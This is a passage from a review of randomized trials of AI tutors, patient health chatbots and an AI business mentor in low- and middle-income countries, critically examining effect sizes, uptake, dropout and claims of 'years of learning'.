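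Pupils in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, and 0.08 SD more in the second year. These intent-to-treat estimates include pupils who had improved enough to leave the catch-up sessions. For pupils who stayed in the sessions throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD. This is the effect of attending sessions built around Khan Academy, not of talking to Khanmigo.

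The practice probably accounts for most of the gain. Each hour on the site brought a gain of about 0.007 SD, while an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 in the classrooms that used it best. Among pupils who had Khanmigo, those who chatted more did not learn more once the researchers allowed for how many skills each pupil had mastered. The trial cannot rule out some benefit from the tutor, because the chosen grades received the tutor and the practice site together, but pupils seldom chatted with it and so are unlikely to have gained much from it. Khan Academy's leaders have called Khanmigo "a non-event" for most students.

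The programme cost about $15 per pupil per year, so a gain of this size may be good value. It is also possible to get pupils to use an assistant more, as classroom use was high in a trial in Sierra Leone. In a smaller experiment in the Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and colleagues made some pupils use an AI tutor after each mistake. The tutor's help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but the gain on a test a week later was small and uncertain.

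### What 5 percent uptake does to an effect

Practice software often looks most effective among its heaviest users, who are a small minority and chose to be heavy users. Oreopoulos and Low cite Laurence Holt's name for this, the "5 percent problem". Suppose a tutoring product raises scores by 0.38 SD among pupils who use it as recommended, and 5 percent of pupils do. If the other 95 percent gain nothing, the average gain is

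0.05 × 0.38 SD + 0.95 × 0 = 0.019 SD.

A gain of 0.38 SD would lift the median pupil to about the 65th percentile, while a gain of 0.019 SD would lift her by less than one percentile point. Both figures describe the same product, so a developer can truthfully advertise the larger gain even though a ministry that buys the product for every school gets the smaller one. If a quarter of pupils used it and the new users gained as much as the first ones, the average gain would be almost 0.1 SD.

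Even 0.019 SD may be an overestimate, because the 0.38 SD may partly reflect a head start that the heavy users already had. Detecting such a diluted effect also takes about 400 times as many pupils as detecting 0.38 SD, because the required sample size is proportional to the inverse square of the effect.

### Patient chatbots: use, intentions and knowledge

Studies of chatbots for patients measure outcomes ranging from messages sent to tuberculosis cured. Use is the easiest to measure. One of the pilots that Djimeu Wouabe and colleagues review was Nena, a Kenyan chatbot on sexual and reproductive health. It sent 1,119 referrals to a local clinic, but the team could not determine whether anyone went. The referrals show that people used Nena, but not whether it changed what they did.

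*Designing conversational intelligence* (Rasoli, Ebrahimisadrabadi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 15 studies of chatbots for pregnancy and the months after birth. It reports that 62 to 78 percent of users stayed for six months, and recommends rapid adoption in poorer countries. But it treats chatbots that match patterns in the text or follow a fixed script as if they were language models. One of the included studies had five participants, and another tested a system that was right half the time. The review is not good evidence that assistants built on language models keep pregnant women engaged, let alone improve their health.

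There is stronger evidence for a COVID-19 vaccine chatbot in Kenya and Nigeria, but only that it changed people's intentions. The Center for Global Development, the University of Chicago and the Busara Center for Behavioral Economics built it for people hesitant about vaccination, and more than 22,000 people used it in English on Facebook Messenger. According to allAfrica, it raised users' intention and willingness to be vaccinated by 4 to 5 percent, with the strongest effects among the most hesitant. Fewer people probably went on to a clinic, since people often don't do what they intend. All the users were already on social media and could read English, so they had passed most of the steps at which other chatbots lose people. The Cambridge reviewers found measurable benefits in only two of their 54 studies.

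Talking to a chatbot can also move opinions the wrong way. *Effectiveness of chatbots on COVID vaccine confidence and acceptance* reports randomized trials in 2022 in Thailand, Hong Kong and Singapore. Thailand is the only LMIC of the three. Each trial compared people who used a vaccine chatbot for a week with people who did not. Among Thai parents and guardians, 4 percent of users lost confidence in the vaccine's effectiveness, compared with 17 percent of non-users. In Hong Kong, however, 26 percent of users became less willing to have a child vaccinated, compared with 12 percent of non-users. The researchers made many comparisons in small groups, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

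Li and colleagues ran the largest trial of an assistant built on a language model. Participants in 11 Chinese provinces each had one consultation with P&P Care, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A randomly chosen group first had access to short videos on how to open a conversation with it, how long to spend and how to end it. Raters who did not know which group a person was in read the conversations and scored how well each person understood their own health needs, an outcome close to knowledge. On a five-point scale, those offered the videos averaged 2.95 and the others 2.34, a difference of roughly half an SD.

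Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial tested the videos and cannot show whether patients are better off with P&P Care than without it. The researchers had wanted a group receiving usual care, but doctors were scarce and reluctant to be recorded. Instead they collected 110 ordinary clinic consultations and found that the chatbot's conversations scored higher, including on diagnosis. That comparison is much weaker because patients weren't randomly assigned to the clinics, and because scoring transcripts gives little credit for examining the patient, which clinicians did in 39 percent of the recorded visits.

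The score is also open to question because people offered the videos wrote longer conversations, which gave the raters more evidence of understanding to find. The two groups also did not differ significantly when participants rated their own awareness. Even so, the result is encouraging because people in the British experiment by Bean and colleagues often left out important symptoms. A few half-minute videos may be a cheap way to improve what users tell an assistant. The benefit was 0.53 points in rural areas and 0.73 in towns.

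Other Chinese researchers have run randomized trials of such assistants. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested one for patients moving from primary care to a specialist. Huang, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, compared another with traditional health education in a single hospital, mainly to explore feasibility.

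### Patient chatbots: behaviour and health

Vaccination is a convenient trial outcome because clinics record it. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, a cluster-randomized trial among the parents of Chinese schoolgirls. In Argentina, an upper-middle-income country, a large randomized trial in Chaco province compared a WhatsApp chatbot with a one-way reminder. *A Behaviourally Informed Chatbot Increases Vaccination Rates in Argentina* reports that the chatbot led to more vaccinations. A vaccine chatbot has an easier task than ParentText did, because a user can get all the benefit from one conversation and one clinic visit.

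Chadwick and colleagues' study in Karnataka compared two ways of choosing messages about diet and exercise. One group received a fixed series of 57 messages over six months. For the other group, software picked messages based on each person's answers to weekly questions, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts choices according to feedback. The software selected from messages that experts had already written and did not use a language model.

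After six months the researchers found no significant difference in behaviour or health. The odds of reporting at least 30 minutes of activity a day were the same in both groups (odds ratio 1.0, interval 0.7 to 1.3). The odds of eating fruit daily were 1.4 times as high with tailored messages, but the interval ran from 0.8 to 2.3. Body mass index, the one health outcome, was almost the same in both groups (interval for the difference −0.6 to 0.5).

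The study by Chadwick and colleagues had no group without messages, so it does not show that simple messages can change behaviour. They conclude that simple messages can do this without complex AI, but the result would look the same whether both programmes worked or neither did. The comparison was also not randomized, and the researchers dropped the 34 people who had not completed the sign-up from the fixed-message group only. Still, the study provides no evidence that tailoring adds anything, and a funder would want some before paying for it.

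The South African pilot came closest to measuring recovery. Treatment succeeded for 90 percent of the 42 patients who used the chatbot and 75 percent of the 102 who received standard care. Treatment counted as successful if a test showed a cure or if the patient finished treatment without missing more than two monthly pill collections in a row, so the measure partly reflects behaviour.

The two groups were very different from the start because patients needed a smartphone to enrol. Secondary school was the highest qualification for 57 percent of chatbot users and 19 percent of the others, and more of the chatbot users had jobs. After adjustment for sex, age, education and employment, the difference shrank to 12.8 percentage points, with an interval from 4.8 points worse to 30.4 points better. The adjusted odds of success were 2.4 times as high with the chatbot, compared with an average of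 1.14 times in a review of 76 studies of digital tools for tuberculosis treatment. Some of that gap probably comes from the kind of patient who owns a smartphone, though the chatbot might be that much better than earlier tools.

Richardson and colleagues say that their comparison is not causal, and they have begun a randomized trial in ten clinics, with data collection due to finish in 2027. The trial should settle whether the chatbot helps patients who can use it, but two thirds of those screened in the pilot clinic could not use it.

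## AI tutors and learning

Schools can avoid most uptake problems by scheduling time for pupils to use an assistant. Researchers have tried this in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, where pupils with an AI tutor outscored the control group by between a quarter and just over a third of a standard deviation. The researchers have described these gains as equivalent to a year or more of schooling. Pupils probably did learn more, but it is unclear how much more, and how much of the gain came from the AI.

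*Effective and Scalable Math Support* (Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues, 2024) tested Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in Ghana. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft Copilot, a general chatbot then running on GPT-4, as an English tutor in Nigeria. In Sierra Leone, a team from Google and Fab AI, an education technology organisation, tested Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that asks pupils questions and gives few answers (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026).

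| | Ghana | Nigeria | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of randomization | 11 schools | 1,328 volunteers | 48 classrooms |
| Pupils in the main analysis | 477 | 654 | 1,423 |
| Time with the tutor | 1 hour a week, February to August | 18 hours over six weeks | 12 hours over eight weeks |
| What the control group did | Study hall without the tutor | Nothing extra | Ordinary mathematics lessons |
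| Gain (intent-to-treat) | 0.36 SD | 0.31 SD overall, 0.238 in English | 0.258 SD |

### Ghana: an hour a week in study hall

Rising Academies, a school network, built Rori and tested it in 11 of its own schools. Rori takes pupils through a set curriculum of more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. A pupil who gets stuck receives a hint, then a worked solution. Language models interpret what pupils type, so pupils can answer and ask questions in their own words.

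Henkel and colleagues gave Rori to five randomly chosen schools and compared them with the other six. Pupils in grades 3 to 8 used it on phones for two half-hour study periods a week, and teachers stepped in only to fix technical problems. Everyone kept the same mathematics lessons. Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. The Rori group's average score rose by 5.13 questions and the control group's by 2.12, a difference of about three questions.

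The researchers report that chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand trials. But they calculated this as if they had randomized 477 pupils individually, when they had randomized 11 schools, and pupils at the same school tend to resemble each other. If a tenth of the variation in pupils' progress came from differences between schools, a figure chosen only for illustration, the margin of error on the three-question difference would grow from about 1.2 questions either way to about 3.2, and the confidence interval would just include zero.

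Dropout is also a problem. Of the pupils who took the first test, 30 percent of the Rori group and 20 percent of the control group missed the second, mostly because they attended school irregularly. The researchers argue that this difference matters little because they measured each pupil's progress. But if irregular attenders also progress more slowly, the comparison could still be biased, because the Rori group lost more of them.

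The Rori pupils spent an hour of study hall each week on mathematics, while the control pupils could presumably spend it on any subject. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra practice, which a worksheet could also provide. Rising Academies made the product, ran the schools and employed one of the researchers, and the paper does not identify who wrote the test. The test covered grades 3 to 5, and some older pupils had full marks before the trial began, which would hide any progress they made. At a marginal cost of about $5 per pupil, Rori is cheap enough to be worth a larger trial, but this trial is the weakest of the three.

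### Nigeria: volunteers after school

In June and July 2024, first-year senior secondary pupils at nine public schools in Benin City could sign up for an after-school English programme, and 52 percent did. A lottery gave 657 of them a place, while the other 671 continued with their ordinary classes. The programme consisted of twelve 90-minute sessions in a computer lab, in groups of about 30, with two pupils to a computer.

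Teachers received three days of training. They started each session with a prepared prompt on a topic from the curriculum, then walked around keeping the pairs on task, but they did not teach. The prompts told Copilot to act as a tutor and have pupils work out the answers themselves. Power cuts, bad connections and trouble creating accounts took up some of the time. Pupils attended 72 percent of sessions on average. World Bank staff ran the evaluation, which the Mastercard Foundation funded.

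Experts wrote a multiple-choice test based on the national curriculum. Most questions were on English, but some were on AI and digital skills, and the gain was largest on AI (0.31 SD). The control pupils had no lessons on AI, so the overall gain of 0.31 SD overstates the gain a school would care about. The gain in English was 0.238 SD. Pupils with places also did better in the schools' own end-of-term English exam, by 0.21 SD. This result is more convincing because the researchers did not set that exam and it covered much more than the programme had.

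Dropout was worse than in Ghana. Only 64 percent of the pupils with places and 50 percent of the controls took the final test. De Simone and colleagues used Lee bounds to check how much this could affect the results. This method removes the surplus test-takers from the group with the higher test-taking rate, assuming first that they were its best scorers and then that they were its worst. The researchers report that the overall effect stays between 0.255 and 0.327 SD.

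That range looks too narrow. The surplus is about 22 percent of the test-takers in the Copilot group. Removing the top 22 percent of a bell curve lowers its average by about 0.38 SD, which would put the bounds near −0.07 and 0.69. The researchers also adjusted for school, which should narrow the range, but probably not to a tenth of its width. The worst case is unlikely. A second check, which gives more weight to the kinds of pupils who tended to drop out, put the gain at 0.19 SD in English and 0.13 SD on the school exam. Leaving out the largest school, which has a third of the pupils, halves the effect on the whole test to 0.16 SD.

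Did the programme work because of the AI, or because pupils spent 18 more hours on English? The trial cannot separate the two. Adam and Lester (2026), in *How is AI Disrupting Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, a review for the research partnership EdTech Hub, point out that the control group had no equivalent after-school programme. The gain could come from the contact time, from access to computers, or from the tutoring. (They also object that the pupils were volunteers. That limits whom the result applies to, but it does not bias the comparison, since the lottery took place among volunteers.)

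De Simone and colleagues reply that tutoring by people has little effect unless it is one-to-one or in small groups, so a teacher supervising 30 pupils is unlikely to explain the whole gain. This is reasonable, but it relies on studies from other places, and extra practice can help without a tutor. The researchers propose trials with additional groups to separate the effect of extra time from that of the chatbot. Some control pupils attended the early sessions because teachers did not turn them away, which would make the measured effect too small.

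### Sierra Leone: half of the mathematics lessons

The Sierra Leone trial controls for teaching time much better, because Gemini replaced lessons instead of adding to them. It took place in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, from October to December 2025. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the participating classrooms to use Gemini's Guided Learning in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. The others kept their usual lessons.

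In each Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer, the class discussed what it had found, and the teacher summed up. One pupil in each pair typed while the other took notes and contributed ideas, and they swapped roles every lesson. Teachers planned the lessons and wrote the opening prompts. Use was much higher than the team had expected. Classes averaged about 15 hours, more than the 12 requested, and 69 percent of pupils reached 12 hours.

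All the teachers attended the same day of training before the researchers randomly assigned classes to Gemini or control, so a difference in training cannot explain the result. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, which makes it less likely that the Gemini classes had better teachers.

Google had an interest in the result, and its staff led the collaboration and the writing of the report. The team took about as many precautions as could be expected short of handing over the whole study. It registered its analysis plan in advance, Fab AI led the impact evaluation, and a research firm called Laterite collected the data. Oxford MeasurEd, a consultancy, wrote and scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered the term's topics and half covered broader or earlier material.

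After adjusting for pupils' starting scores, the gain was 0.258 SD, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.488, so the data fit anything from almost no benefit to a very large one. Without the adjustment, the gain was 0.216 SD and not statistically significant. The adjusted estimate is better because the Gemini classes happened to start about 0.17 SD behind the others, but the result is close enough to the usual threshold that its significance depends on the adjustment.

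The effect also differed widely between grades. In the 32 grade 8 classrooms the gain was about 0.35 SD, but in the 16 grade 7 classrooms pupils with Gemini scored 0.08 SD below the control group. The team had planned in advance to analyze the grades separately, so the difference was not found by searching through the data. The grade 7 loss is small and comes from few classrooms, so it may be chance, but there is no sign in the trial that the lessons helped grade 7.

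Even a clean comparison between classrooms measures the combined effect of everything the Gemini classes received. Their pupils had devices, worked in pairs and followed a structured lesson, and a monitor at each school charged the tablets and dealt with technical faults. *Teaching with Gemini* acknowledges this and credits the teachers' planning as much as the software. A control group doing structured pair work on paper would show how much Gemini itself added.

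Even with identical training, a teacher who taught both kinds of class and had limited time to prepare may have put more of it into the Gemini lessons. The report argues that any spillover between classes would make the effect look smaller, since control pupils might pick up something useful, but uneven preparation would make it look larger. The control group's scores barely moved over the term (a gain of 0.007 SD, with a standard error of 0.09). That may be normal for schools where pupils learn little in nine weeks, or the control classes may have had less attention than usual.

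Google ran an earlier trial in the United Kingdom, a high-income country. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on 165 pupils who used a chat service for mathematics, some with human tutors and some with a Google model whose messages a tutor checked before sending. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the model's drafts with almost no changes, and pupils who chatted with the model did at least as well as those who chatted with people. Because both groups used the same kind of chat, this trial isolates the model's effect better. It did not test the model in a classroom where no expert checks the messages.

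### Years of learning

Google DeepMind's announcement of the result, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026), equates the eight-week gain with "roughly 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical learning progress". De Simone and colleagues equate their gain with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, and Henkel and colleagues claim about one extra year.

The conversion to years of schooling divides the trial's gain by the gain from an ordinary school year. For the yearly gain, *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies* cites a World Bank report, which estimates that a year of school in LMICs raises literacy by 0.15 to 0.21 SD. The Sierra Leone trial's gain of 0.258 SD therefore converts to 1.2 to 1.7 years (0.258 ÷ 0.21 and 0.258 ÷ 0.15).

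The result in years of schooling is large mainly because the schools teach little in a year, so even a modest improvement equals a lot of schooling. Adam and Lester describe a Kenyan preschool programme that raised scores by 0.53 SD, which they equate with about seven months of progress under British guidelines. At the World Bank's rate, it would be two and a half to three and a half years. Henkel and colleagues instead compare the Rori group's extra progress with what the control group learned between the tests. At the World Bank's rate, their "extra year" would be about two years.

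The World Bank's conversion rate also describes literacy in general, while the trials tested mathematics or English, partly on topics that pupils had just studied, which are easier to improve on. A gain of "1.7 years" does not mean that a pupil knows next year's syllabus. Converted to years of schooling, the confidence interval for the Sierra Leone result runs from about a month and a half to more than three years.

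The announcement gives a higher figure, 1.8 to 2.5 years, for pupils who reached 12 hours. That figure is based on an estimated effect of 0.380 SD among users, which is probably too high because the estimate treats a pupil with ten hours of Gemini lessons as a non-user who gained nothing. At the report's own estimate of 0.016 SD per hour, 12 hours would produce a gain of only about 0.19 SD.

Extrapolating over time produces stranger numbers. De Simone and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.031 SD per session attended and multiply it by the 72 sessions in a full school year, which gives 2.23 SD. At the World Bank's rate, that would equal 11 to 15 years of schooling in one year. They assume that later sessions would help as much as early ones, but twelve sessions are too few to test this.

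The Nigerian study also estimates that the gain in English would raise wages by 14 percent, using data from Kenya because it had none for Nigeria. If the wage rise lasts for a 40-year career, the programme returns $161 to $260 for every dollar spent. But the study tested pupils at the end of the programme, and nobody knows whether the gain lasted even until the next school year. The same is true of the trials in Ghana and Sierra Leone.

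Plainer comparisons are more useful than conversions to years of learning. The Rori group answered three more questions out of 35 than it would have without the tutor. In Sierra Leone, the gain would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. De Simone and colleagues cite a review in which the median effect of education trials in low- and middle-income countries was 0.10 SD, and all three results are well above that.

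### When the assistant gives the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that tested pupils with and without AI help and found opposite results. The experiment took place in the autumn of 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, an upper-middle-income country. Nearly a thousand pupils in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15 percent of the term's mathematics.

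In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Each exam question closely resembled one of the practice problems. The researchers randomized classrooms, and only the practice period differed between groups. One group used textbooks and notes. A second also had a GPT-4 chatbot that followed the pupil's instructions, much like ChatGPT. The third had the same model with a much longer prompt, which contained the correct solution, common mistakes and advice from teachers. The prompt instructed the model to ask what the pupil had tried and to give hints without revealing the full solution.

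Teachers wrote the problems, and independent graders marked the work. The table shows the average marks. For the chatbot groups, these are the control group's average plus the estimated effect.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with safeguards | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than the control group, which used books, on practice problems but 17 percent lower in the exam. The exam loss was about 0.19 SD, with a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 10 percentage points. The chatbot with safeguards more than doubled practice marks and made almost no difference to exam marks. Its confidence interval, from about 3 percentage points worse to 2 better, rules out both a large benefit and a large harm.

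The likely reason is that pupils learn mathematics partly by struggling with problems, and a chatbot that supplies the answer lets them skip this. But the plain chatbot was also often wrong, so perhaps it misled them instead. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* describes how the researchers tried to tell these explanations apart. They asked the chatbot "What is the answer?", the message pupils sent most often, ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It was right only 51 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the error was usually in the method and occasionally only in the arithmetic.

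The researchers found no clear sign that the plain chatbot's errors of method made pupils do worse on matching exam questions, though its arithmetic errors may have carried over a little. Pupils seem to have copied its answers. Arithmetic errors lowered their practice marks about as much as errors of method did, even though a high-school pupil who was following the working should have caught many of them. The pupils' messages also suggest copying. Those with the plain chatbot mostly asked for answers, while those with safeguards wrote more and, over the four sessions, increasingly tried the problems themselves.

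If copying is the explanation, a more accurate chatbot would not solve the problem. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, so pupils who copy from them would get higher practice marks without doing any more of the thinking. Pupils may also not notice that they are learning less. Those with the plain chatbot did not believe that they had learned less than the others, and those whose chatbot had safeguards wrongly believed that they had done significantly better in the exam. Surveys of how much pupils like a tutor, or think it taught them, are therefore poor evidence of learning.

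AI that does part of the work need not harm learning. In the American laboratory experiment by Contractor and Reyes, AI access raised scores on an unaided test. Students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and the test covered the topic rather than writing. In Turkey, by contrast, pupils skipped what the exam tested. The results may differ because the AI took over different parts of the task.

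The Sierra Leone team restricted every pupil's account to Guided Learning. Of the 113,344 messages in the trial, about 5 percent came from conversations in which pupils mainly wanted solutions, and the share fell from 25 percent in the first week to 6 percent in the last. Gemini gave a direct solution in 2.1 percent of its messages. Another Google model did the classification, and the researchers could not link conversations to test scores because pupils shared devices. A school could not hope to limit answer-seeking much further, but this result depended on locked accounts and a teacher in the room. The pupils may have had access to an ordinary chatbot elsewhere. In Bogotá, over 84 percent of pupils whose teachers took part in a recent trial said they used AI tools on their own.

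Several differences could explain why the Turkish tutor with safeguards produced no gain when Guided Learning did. The Turkish pupils had only four sessions. Their control group practised with good materials, in a school with Wi-Fi and computers in its classrooms, so its results were harder to improve on. The researchers also tested pupils straight after each session on problems like those they had practised, when ordinary practice should help most. Chance could explain the difference too, since the Sierra Leone interval extends almost to zero.

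### Assistants for teachers

Teachers can also hand over too much of their work to AI. In the spring of 2025, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth randomly gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish private schools a ChatGPT-based assistant that followed the national curriculum (*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*). The trial lasted ten weeks and included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers used the assistant mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

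Average achievement did not change, but pupils' motivation fell by 0.11 SD. They found the lessons less enjoyable, interesting and important. Among teachers whose pupils already had low marks, confidence and scores on external exams fell. Sungu suspects that stronger teachers edit what the AI writes and weaker ones use it unchanged, but the researchers did not observe lessons or examine the materials. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, so the trial does not compare teaching with and without AI.

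Early results from Colombia are more positive. *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Teachers Close Learning Gaps in Bogota?*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes a randomized trial in 72 public schools of Shaia, an AI tool for planning mathematics lessons. Halfway through the trial, pupils in schools with the tool answered 34.8 percent of questions correctly, against 31.6 percent in the other schools. Both groups had started at about 32 percent. The estimated gain was between 0.22 and 0.46 standard deviations, depending on the method.

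These figures come from a smaller, selected group of pupils, and IPA advises caution until the final results, due in 2026. Bogotá's teachers were also unusually well placed to use such a tool. They averaged 20 years of experience, and most had postgraduate qualifications. If Sungu is right about why weaker teachers did worse, the same tool might help less in school systems with many untrained teachers, where governments most want help.

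### Who gained most

Pupils who were already doing well gained more from the AI tutors. In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD of initial mathematical skill (interval 0.074 to 0.315). Pupils with average initial skill gained 0.25 SD, those who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and those who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Eight weeks of lessons widened the gap between these last two groups by 0.39 SD, more than the programme's average benefit.

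The pattern in Nigeria was similar. The effect on the whole test rose by 0.15 SD for each SD of earlier exam score, so a pupil one SD above the average gained about 0.46 SD and a pupil one SD below it gained about 0.16 SD. Pupils from better-off homes also gained more. De Simone and colleagues mention that the sessions were among many poorer pupils' first experiences with a computer. Stronger and better-off pupils also attended more sessions.

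Girls in Nigeria seemed to gain much more than boys, but the researchers warn that one girls-only school, whose pupils had been doing worse than the others, probably influenced that result. In Sierra Leone, the difference between girls and boys was small and uncertain.

In the Turkish experiment, both chatbots narrowed the gap between pupils' practice marks because weaker pupils got the most help, but the gap did not narrow significantly in the exam. A teacher judging by homework done with AI could therefore wrongly conclude that weaker pupils were catching up.

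The reason stronger pupils gain more is less clear. The Sierra Leone team suspects motivation, digital skills and reading ability, and teachers there reported gaps in pupils' literacy. But pupils' scores on an English reading test did not predict how much they gained. That counts against reading as the main obstacle, although working in pairs may have hidden its effect, since one good reader could read for both pupils.

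Another possibility is that the lessons started too far ahead of the weaker pupils. Teachers chose a topic for the whole class and wrote the opening prompt, so a pupil who had not mastered fractions began with the same question as one who had. Software that first assesses what each pupil knows can avoid this. Adam and Lester cite a pre-chatbot Indian trial of adaptive practice software in which the weakest pupils gained most relative to their progress in ordinary schools. Rori also borrows from teaching methods that start at a pupil's level, but Henkel and colleagues do not report gains by starting score. The average gains from Nigeria and Sierra Leone are the wrong figures for a ministry to plan with if its main aim is to help the pupils furthest behind.

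## Advice to small businesses and farmers

Unlike most pupils with an AI tutor, a shopkeeper or farmer who asks an AI assistant for advice has no teacher in the room and no syllabus to set what she should learn next. She has to judge which suggestions suit her, find the money to carry them out, and bear the loss if they fail. Stronger pupils gained more from AI tutors in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and in a trial of an AI business adviser in Kenya, owners of weaker businesses even ended up worse off with the assistant than without it. Researchers have yet to report any trial results on harvests or income for farm assistants built on language models.

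### A business mentor on WhatsApp

Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran the Kenyan trial in 2023 and published it in *Management Science* as *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. They recruited business owners through Facebook advertisements that did not mention AI, and kept the 640 who completed three surveys before the trial began. The owners ran fast-food stalls, poultry farms, clothes shops and internet cafés, and earned an average profit of about $120 a month. The median owner was 26, had been in business for a year and held a college degree, so they were probably better educated and more comfortable with phones than most Kenyan traders.

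The researchers gave 322 randomly chosen owners free use of a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4. They instructed the model to act as a mentor to Kenyan owners with limited resources and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. An owner could type a suggestion's number to hear more about it. The instructions also steered the model away from costly ideas. If an owner asked how to raise money, for example, it would suggest a *chama*, an informal savings group, rather than venture capital.

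The other 318 owners received a placebo: links to business guides from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. Earlier research had found that such guides rarely help, and hardly any owner in the trial mentioned them afterwards. Both groups received something and were reminded to use it, so the attention that comes with being in a study is less likely to explain a difference between them. Over the next two months the researchers surveyed all the owners four times about profits and revenue, and 97 percent answered every survey.

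Small businesses' earnings vary a lot from week to week, so Otis and colleagues combined weekly and monthly profits and revenue into a single index. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on this index. The estimates in the table come from the 2024 working paper, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, and differ slightly from those in the published article.

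| Owners | Effect on the index | 95% interval | Working paper | Published article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 SD | −0.06 to 0.16 | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Below the median before the trial | −0.09 SD | −0.15 to −0.03 | About 8% worse | Nearly 10% worse |
| Above the median before the trial | 0.19 SD | −0.02 to 0.38 | About 15% better | "May have" gained over 15% |

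The average result is consistent with a useful gain. Monthly profits vary so widely among these businesses that the interval for all owners, converted into profit, runs from about 7 percent lower to 17 percent higher. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect an average improvement of 5 percent, which an owner might be glad to have from a free service.

The control group was necessary because profits rose even without the assistant. Average monthly profit among owners with the assistant rose from 19,010 shillings before the trial to 25,987 afterwards, a gain of 37 percent. In the control group, which had only a few unread guides, it rose from 20,097 shillings to 25,699, or 28 percent.

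### Similar advice, different decisions

Otis and colleagues then tried to find where stronger and weaker owners diverged. They had every question and reply, and their surveys had asked all owners to describe recent changes to their businesses.

Weaker and stronger owners used the assistant in similar ways. Among the weaker owners, 88 percent wrote to it at least once, compared with 84 percent of the stronger ones, and the median in both groups was about nine messages. Both groups asked most often about new business ideas, then about farming and money. The researchers trained a statistical model on most owners' messages to tell stronger owners from weaker ones, then tested it on the messages of the rest. It was right 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than always guessing the larger group.

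The suggestions in the replies were also similar in length and topic, and owners received an average of just under 24 each. The statistical model did no better with the replies than with the questions.

Stronger owners with the assistant made different changes to their businesses from stronger owners without it. They were 10.8 percentage points more likely to mention AI advice without being prompted. They also used about a fifth more unusual words to describe their changes, which the researchers took as a sign that the changes were specific to the business. One owner found another source of electricity for blackouts, and another started renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

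According to the online appendix to the published article, about 53 percent of weaker owners with the assistant mentioned discounts or advertising, both standard measures, compared with 41 percent of weaker owners in the control group. The assistant did not increase such mentions among stronger owners.

Two conversations in the appendix illustrate what selecting advice involves. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did, and was losing customers. The assistant's suggestions included bulk discounts, free samples and selling yoghurt or cheese. The seller later reported that a reliable supplier was hard to find and that customers disliked the new products, and eventually that yoghurt had not worked. The assistant then proposed making cheese and ice cream. The owner of a fast-food stall, from the stronger half, asked how to stand out among rivals beside a minibus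 station. When the assistant made its first suggestions, the owner objected that an unusual menu would raise costs and prices for customers on low incomes. The assistant replied with cheaper versions, such as distinctive dishes made from affordable local ingredients. These are only two of several hundred users, but the stall owner got better advice by telling the assistant why its first suggestions would fail.

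Earlier experiments with AI at work mostly found that it helped weaker workers more, which would narrow the gap between them and stronger workers. In those experiments the researchers set the task, such as writing a press release or answering a customer, so a worker could do well by accepting what the model wrote. The Kenyan owners had to decide for themselves which problem was worth solving and which of many suggestions to act on.

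A discount could plausibly do this much damage. A trader who buys at 80 shillings and sells at 100 loses a tenth of her profit by cutting her price 2 percent, unless the lower price brings in more customers. But discounts and advertising probably explain only part of the result. Among the weaker owners, the assistant led about 12 more in every 100 to mention them. For those 12 to account for the group's whole 8 percent fall in average income, they would have had to lose about two thirds of their income on average. Either the researchers' keyword count missed many of the owners who cut prices, or other choices also did harm.

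The researchers also call this part of their analysis exploratory. Two sets of messages that a statistical model cannot distinguish may still differ in ways that matter to a business. And the analysis does not separate poor judgement from lack of money. An owner with little cash may offer a discount because it is the only suggestion that costs nothing up front, even if she can see that a new product would be better.

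### How far to trust the split

Readers should be wary when a trial finds no effect on average but finds one in a subgroup. Researchers can divide people by age, sex, schooling, location and so on, and some division is likely to look important by chance. If a trial tests 20 divisions and none of them matters, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one will be statistically significant.

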